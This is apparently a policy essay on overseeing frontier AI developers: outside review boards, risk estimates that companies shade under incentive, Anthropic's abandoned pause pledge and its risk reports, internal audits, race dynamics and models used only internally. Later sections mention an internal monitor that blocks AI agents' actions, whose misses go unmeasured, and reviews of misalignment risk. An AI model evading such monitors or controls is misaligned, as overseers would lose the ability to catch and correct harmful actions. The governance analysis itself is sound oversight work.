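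These arguments are hard to settle because the companies disclose so little about their decisions. Aprill said outsiders struggle to judge a company's governance when it doesn't have to make much public. Anthropic publishes more than most about its models, and Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told NPR that it had done "a fairly good job" of analysing what the models can do. However, a reader of a system card can't tell whether a director objected or whether the board saw the results before the launch. A company could publish the date of each board decision, the vote and a short explanation without revealing anything useful to a hacker.

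### An outside body with binding power

Meta has let outsiders overrule it, though not on AI models. Its Oversight Board, launched in 2019, reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on its social networks. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) propose similar bodies for AI developers. These bodies would make specific decisions and publish their reasons.

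Yoshino and Lemos argue that such a body needs the power to make decisions that bind the company, and that the company should have to respond publicly to its non-binding advice. They also say the body should choose its own members, who should come from different parts of the world, serve staggered fixed terms, and be removable only for good reason. The company must not be able to take back the body's funding.

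The body would apply standards that the company can't change whenever they become inconvenient. Meta's Oversight Board uses international human rights law. A body for AI could use commitments the developer had already made, such as a charter. It would also have a clear remit and a duty to act, so it couldn't avoid a difficult case by staying silent.

Anthropic's trust falls short of this. Yoshino and Lemos call it "genuinely innovative" but criticize it for working in "near-total opacity". Its governing agreement isn't public, its trustees serve only one-year terms, and shareholders have poorly understood powers to override it. OpenAI's committee has more binding power because it can halt a release, but its members are directors of the foundation rather than outsiders with their own secure funding.

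By early July 2026 the Oversight Board had issued more than 200 decisions and over 300 recommendations. By its own count, Meta had adopted about 75% of the recommendations at least in part. Yoshino and Lemos, who belong to the Board, think well of it but admit that it is far from perfect.

An important limit of the comparison is that Meta must follow the Oversight Board's rulings on particular posts but only has to consider its recommendations on broader policy. Deciding whether to release a frontier model is more like setting policy for an entire social network. A company that accepts an outsider's ruling on one post may be much less willing to accept one that costs it billions of dollars.

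Timing would also be difficult. The Oversight Board usually hears a case after Meta has acted, and can take weeks or months to decide it. That works reasonably well for posts, which Meta can restore or remove at any time. If a similar body for AI took three months to review every model, the delay would often do society more harm than good, but if it ruled only after release, the model might already have caused harm.

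A developer could start by giving such a body a binding say over the few irreversible steps, above all publishing a powerful model's weights. Waiting three months is easier to justify when a mistake would be permanent, and customers could use the model on the developer's servers in the meantime.

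## How poor risk measurement and competition weaken these controls

These controls all rely on the developer's account of its own model, and an outside body with a binding vote would too. A malus rule can punish executives for releasing a model against the evidence, but the company gathers that evidence. A reserve that grows with expected harm requires an estimate of that harm, and a board votes on a file that staff have written. If the risk estimate is too low, a company can follow all its rules and still release a dangerous model.

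### What German banks did with their own estimates

In 2007 Germany introduced rules that let large banks use their own models to set part of their capital requirements. For each borrower, a bank estimated the chance of default within a year, and a higher estimate meant it needed more capital. Supervisors had to approve the models first, so a bank moved its loans to the new system one group at a time. It also estimated the chance of default for loans it had not yet moved, but those estimates did not affect its capital requirements.

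Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used this overlap as a test in *The limits of model-based regulation*. If a manufacturer owes money to two banks and only one has moved its loan to the new system, the two banks' estimates of its risk should still agree on average. In the 2021 working-paper version, they found that banks' estimates were 22–29% lower when capital depended on them. For a typical borrower, this cut the required capital by 12.5–17.5%.

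The banks seem to have known that their estimates were too low, because they charged at least as much interest on these loans as on the others. If the banks had used actual default rates instead of their estimates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the loans under the new system, an increase of 76%. The understatement was largest at banks that were short of capital, which had the most to gain from it, and under the version of the rules that gave banks the most discretion.

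Estimates for existing loans didn't change significantly when a bank moved them to the new system, but the error was larger for loans that banks made after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. This may have happened without anyone deciding to cheat, because these models have thousands of settings and staff may have looked harder for mistakes that raised the capital requirement than for ones that lowered it.

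An error of this size wouldn't change the decision in the worked example. With a charge of 20% of the expected harm, the company still prefers to delay if staff report the 2% chance of disaster from an immediate release as 1.4%. It releases the model immediately only if they report a chance below 1%.

But an AI developer's estimate could easily be wrong by more than that, and it is much harder to check. Researchers could compare the German banks' estimates with thousands of actual loans. If a developer puts the chance of disaster at 1% per release and the true figure is 2%, it still has a 67% chance of getting through 20 releases without a disaster, compared with 82% if the estimate were right. Outsiders therefore learn very little from 20 uneventful releases about which figure is correct.

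### Thresholds that a company doesn't want to reach

Anthropic's safety framework used to resemble the German rules in that a finding of greater danger placed a heavier burden on the company. Above the highest thresholds, Anthropic would have needed to protect its models from theft by state-backed hackers. The framework implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the framework's 2026 revision, saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by something equally drastic. He wrote that declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company". He described enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous capabilities or that safeguards were on track, but he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. According to GovAI,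 Anthropic gave this perverse incentive as one reason for changing the policy.

Karnofsky's account is weaker evidence than the German loan records because he had been arguing for the change for about a year, and the pressure he describes supported his argument. Still, a company adviser gains little by admitting that staff had a reason to play down danger, and his account fits what happened at the banks.

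Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, but doubts about its risk estimates continued. That August it published a Risk Report that covered, among other things, how much AI was speeding up its own research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets its policy's threshold for this speedup if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI could plausibly be the cause.

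Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI in its public report, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in a private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR, which read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

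In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

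It is very uncertain how much AI progress has sped up. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores put progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa reports that other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With this much room for judgement, staff can reach the answer that suits their employer without being dishonest.

It isn't clear that this is what happened. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic warned readers it was less confident than before that it was below the threshold. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, praised the company for revealing a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. But the understatement came after the pledge was removed, so removing a severe penalty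 for bad news doesn't guarantee a frank report.

METR's work also shows how much an outside reviewer depends on the company. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

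*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), another review of the August report, is based only on the company's internal version. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review but did neither, and METR expects different terms in future. Outside review can still improve a report. After examining an earlier report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

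### Auditors who report to the board

Internal auditors could see information that Anthropic withheld from METR's readers. They work for the company or a firm it hires, but report to its board, not to the managers they examine. Banks and listed companies have had them for decades. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that checks on AI developers extend beyond particular models and security certificates to how the companies are run.

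An audit programme has five stages. At an AI developer, they might work like this:

1. The chief audit executive, who leads the auditors, learns how the company makes release decisions and who can change them.
2. The auditors list the ways in which a risk estimate could go wrong and judge how serious each would be. Testers might run out of time, for example, or a manager might leave a bad result out of the report.
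3. They draw up a list of everything they could examine, from the design of a test to the powers of the safety committee.
4. The chief audit executive proposes what to examine over the coming months, and the board approves the plan.
5. The auditors carry out the plan and give the board their findings.

For the August report, auditors could have traced the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" to the original data and compared the public and private versions. They could then have told directors that the public version left out a doubt included in the private one, and directors could have asked why without needing to understand the benchmarks.

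Gomez and colleagues compare audits of models, the systems around them, and the company's governance. Auditing a model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a release, and produces results that go out of date quickly. A governance audit checks whether the safety committee met, saw the test results, and had its decisions carried out. It is much cheaper, and its findings stay valid longer. But a committee can follow every procedure and still rely on a bad test, so a developer needs both model and governance audits.

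Major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a company that audited its testing once a year would release about three between audits. It could instead audit governance yearly and examine the evidence for each major release as staff produce it. Gomez and colleagues also suggest that an internal chief could bring in outside specialists and give them access only to what they need, which would limit the risk of leaks.

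Auditors on the payroll may be reluctant to embarrass a powerful founder. It would help to pay both the auditors and the head of risk in cash and to require the board's consent to dismiss them. But even fearless auditors can only establish whether an estimate follows from the evidence, so they couldn't have told Anthropic's board whether the true rate of progress was 1.1 or 2.9 times the old one.

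A board can deal with that uncertainty by deciding in advance which end of the range counts. If the rule applies whenever the upper end exceeds two, staff gain nothing by nudging the central estimate down from 2.1 to 1.9. But they then have a reason to report a narrow range, and the company will sometimes take expensive precautions it doesn't need.

Simple rules are another partial answer. Behn and colleagues concluded that sophisticated rules can backfire when manipulation is hard to detect. A developer could require board approval for any model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, regardless of its test results. Staff would find that rule harder to get around, although it would apply equally to safe and dangerous models of the same size.

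### Why one company finds it hard to wait

A company with accurate risk estimates may still release too early if it expects competitors to do so. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models firms racing to build AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people (summarised by UChicago Harris, 2026, the policy school where two of them teach). Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Being first is very valuable, but an unsafe system could cause a catastrophe that hurts every firm.

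As more firms join the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Powerful AI then arrives sooner and a catastrophe becomes more likely.

Firms may keep racing even when they expect to lose by it. Suppose there are two firms, and the winner gains $100 billion. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe that costs each firm $200 billion. Each firm expects to lose $10 billion (50% × 100 − 30% × 200). But if one drops out and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 25%, the firm that dropped out expects to lose $50 billion. Both therefore race, although both would be better off if neither did. (These figures are invented.)

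In the model, when there are few firms, giving them more resources, such as computing power, can improve safety because they can spend more on safety alongside their work on capabilities. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

Reserves take money away from developers, so with only a few companies at the frontier, a large flat reserve might lead them to spend less on safety. A reserve that shrinks when a company makes its model safer is less likely to have that effect. This reasoning rests on a theoretical model, and nobody has measured how actual developers would respond.

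### Anthropic gives up its pause pledge

According to UChicago Harris, if one firm can convince the others that it will go slower and spend more on safety, they should slow down too. Anthropic gave up its pledge because it expected that other firms would not slow down even if it did.

Anthropic released the new version of its policy on 24 February 2026. In it, the company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted by PC Gamer. It argued that the developer that paused would then lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

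Karnofsky added that some companies close behind would see a pause as an opportunity, not a warning. He also thought a pause probably wouldn't alarm governments, because the evidence would be too ambiguous. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, even after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped in those circumstances might appear to be raising a false alarm.

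Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise of regular Risk Reports and a published list of safety goals. Karnofsky thinks a goal that staff can reach improves safety more than a threat to stop everything. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to misuse for weapons, which was a difficult but achievable goal.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Other critics said that employees had repeatedly described the policy as binding, and that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, although he accepted that the company was partly responsible for the impression that it was bound. Some critics also pointed to the money that Anthropic's leaders stood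 to make from its growth.

The critics are right that a promise isn't worth much if the company can withdraw it when keeping it becomes expensive. Rivals have little reason to believe such a promise, so Anthropic's experience doesn't refute the model, in which rivals slow down only if they believe the commitment. To be believed, a company would have to give someone else the power to enforce its promise, such as trustees its executives can't overrule. Even then, competitors might prefer to take its customers rather than slow down.

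### Five developers and one mistake

Competition also weakens a board's approval right, however good the board is. In the earlier calculation, executives and a board who had to agree approved 9% of unsound releases. Now suppose five developers each have an equally unsound model and decide independently. The chance that at least one of them releases it is:

1 − (91% × 91% × 91% × 91% × 91%) = 38%

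If executives decided alone at all five developers, the chance that at least one would approve an unsound release would be 83%. Requiring board approval at all five lowers that chance to 38%, but it rises to 52% if a single company lacks this requirement. To bring the chance for the whole industry down to 9%, each developer would have to approve only about 2% of unsound releases, and it would probably have to refuse many more sound ones as well.

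The developers' decisions wouldn't be fully independent, since companies use similar tests and watch one another. If all five always reached the same decision, the chance of a mistake would be 9%, but a mistake would put five dangerous models on the market at once.

A shared outside reviewer could help. Suppose the reviewer must also approve every release, is as accurate as the executives and the board, and makes independent mistakes. Each company's rate of releasing unsound models falls from 9% to 2.7%, and the chance that at least one unsound model is released falls to about 13%. However, companies would also refuse 27% of sound releases instead of 19%.

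Shared rules would also make delay less costly. In the worked example, the company makes $4 billion by releasing now but only $2 billion by delaying, because competitors win some of its customers. It would lose fewer customers if competitors had to do the same safety work. Once its gain from a delayed release reached $2.5 billion, the company would do as well under the shared rule as it now does by releasing immediately, and could support the rule out of self-interest. But a company that broke the rule while the others kept it might gain more than $4 billion, so someone would have to check that companies comply.

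In November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

UChicago Harris quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that companies may want such rules not only out of public spirit but also because the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. That motive is a reason to check whether a particular rule makes AI safer or just keeps new companies out, though not a reason to reject such rules. The check is particularly important because, according to the model, fewer competitors may be safer.

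### Models that only the company uses

Most of these controls apply when a company releases a model to the public, but by then the company may have been using it for months. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the gains METR described came from unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best one made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very loose evidence, and Anthropic's models were improving at only about twice the old rate.

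Anthropic also runs many AI agents internally, with about 30,000 working at the same time on its most-used internal platform in August, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The company analysed over a billion of their decisions that month, and its automatic monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. Staff reviewed about 50 high-priority cases a week. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions the monitor missed.

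Stricter rules for public releases could make the problem worse. In the worked example, withholding the model was worth nothing to anyone. Suppose instead that the company can use the withheld model for its own research, which brings it $2.5 billion and carries a 1% chance of the $500 billion disaster. Suppose also that nobody else benefits, and leave out any internal use before a release. A reserve costs the company 20% of the expected harm. In billions of dollars:

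| Option | Value to society | Value to the company, no reserve | Reserve for releases only | Reserve for releases and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Internal use only | −2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Without a reserve, the company releases the model now. If the reserve covers only releases, the company keeps the model for internal use, which is slightly worse for society than releasing it now. If the reserve also covers internal use, the company chooses to delay.

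Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

A company could extend its pay rules to internal use by applying them from the day a model becomes available to most employees, a date that Anthropic was able to give METR. Executives who opened a model to staff before testers had finished would forfeit deferred pay, even if the public never got access. The company should also review bonuses for fast research, because a research manager whose bonus depends on quick results has the same reason to rush a model into internal use as a product manager does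 to rush a launch.

A model used only inside the company has no sales, so its reserve could depend on how many agents the company runs, what they can do without a person's consent, and which systems they can reach. The company would then save money by giving agents less access. Staff can count agents more reliably than they can estimate the chance of a disaster, and auditors can check the count against computer logs.

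A developer could require its directors to approve opening a much more capable model to most employees and, separately, letting it help build its successor. Amodei's waiting period would give them time to consider the second decision. They shouldn't have to approve every version, because that would slow all work, including safety research, and testers need access from the start. A board could begin by letting 50 researchers use the model but not allowing the model to change any training code. Access would stay at that level unless the directors approved more.
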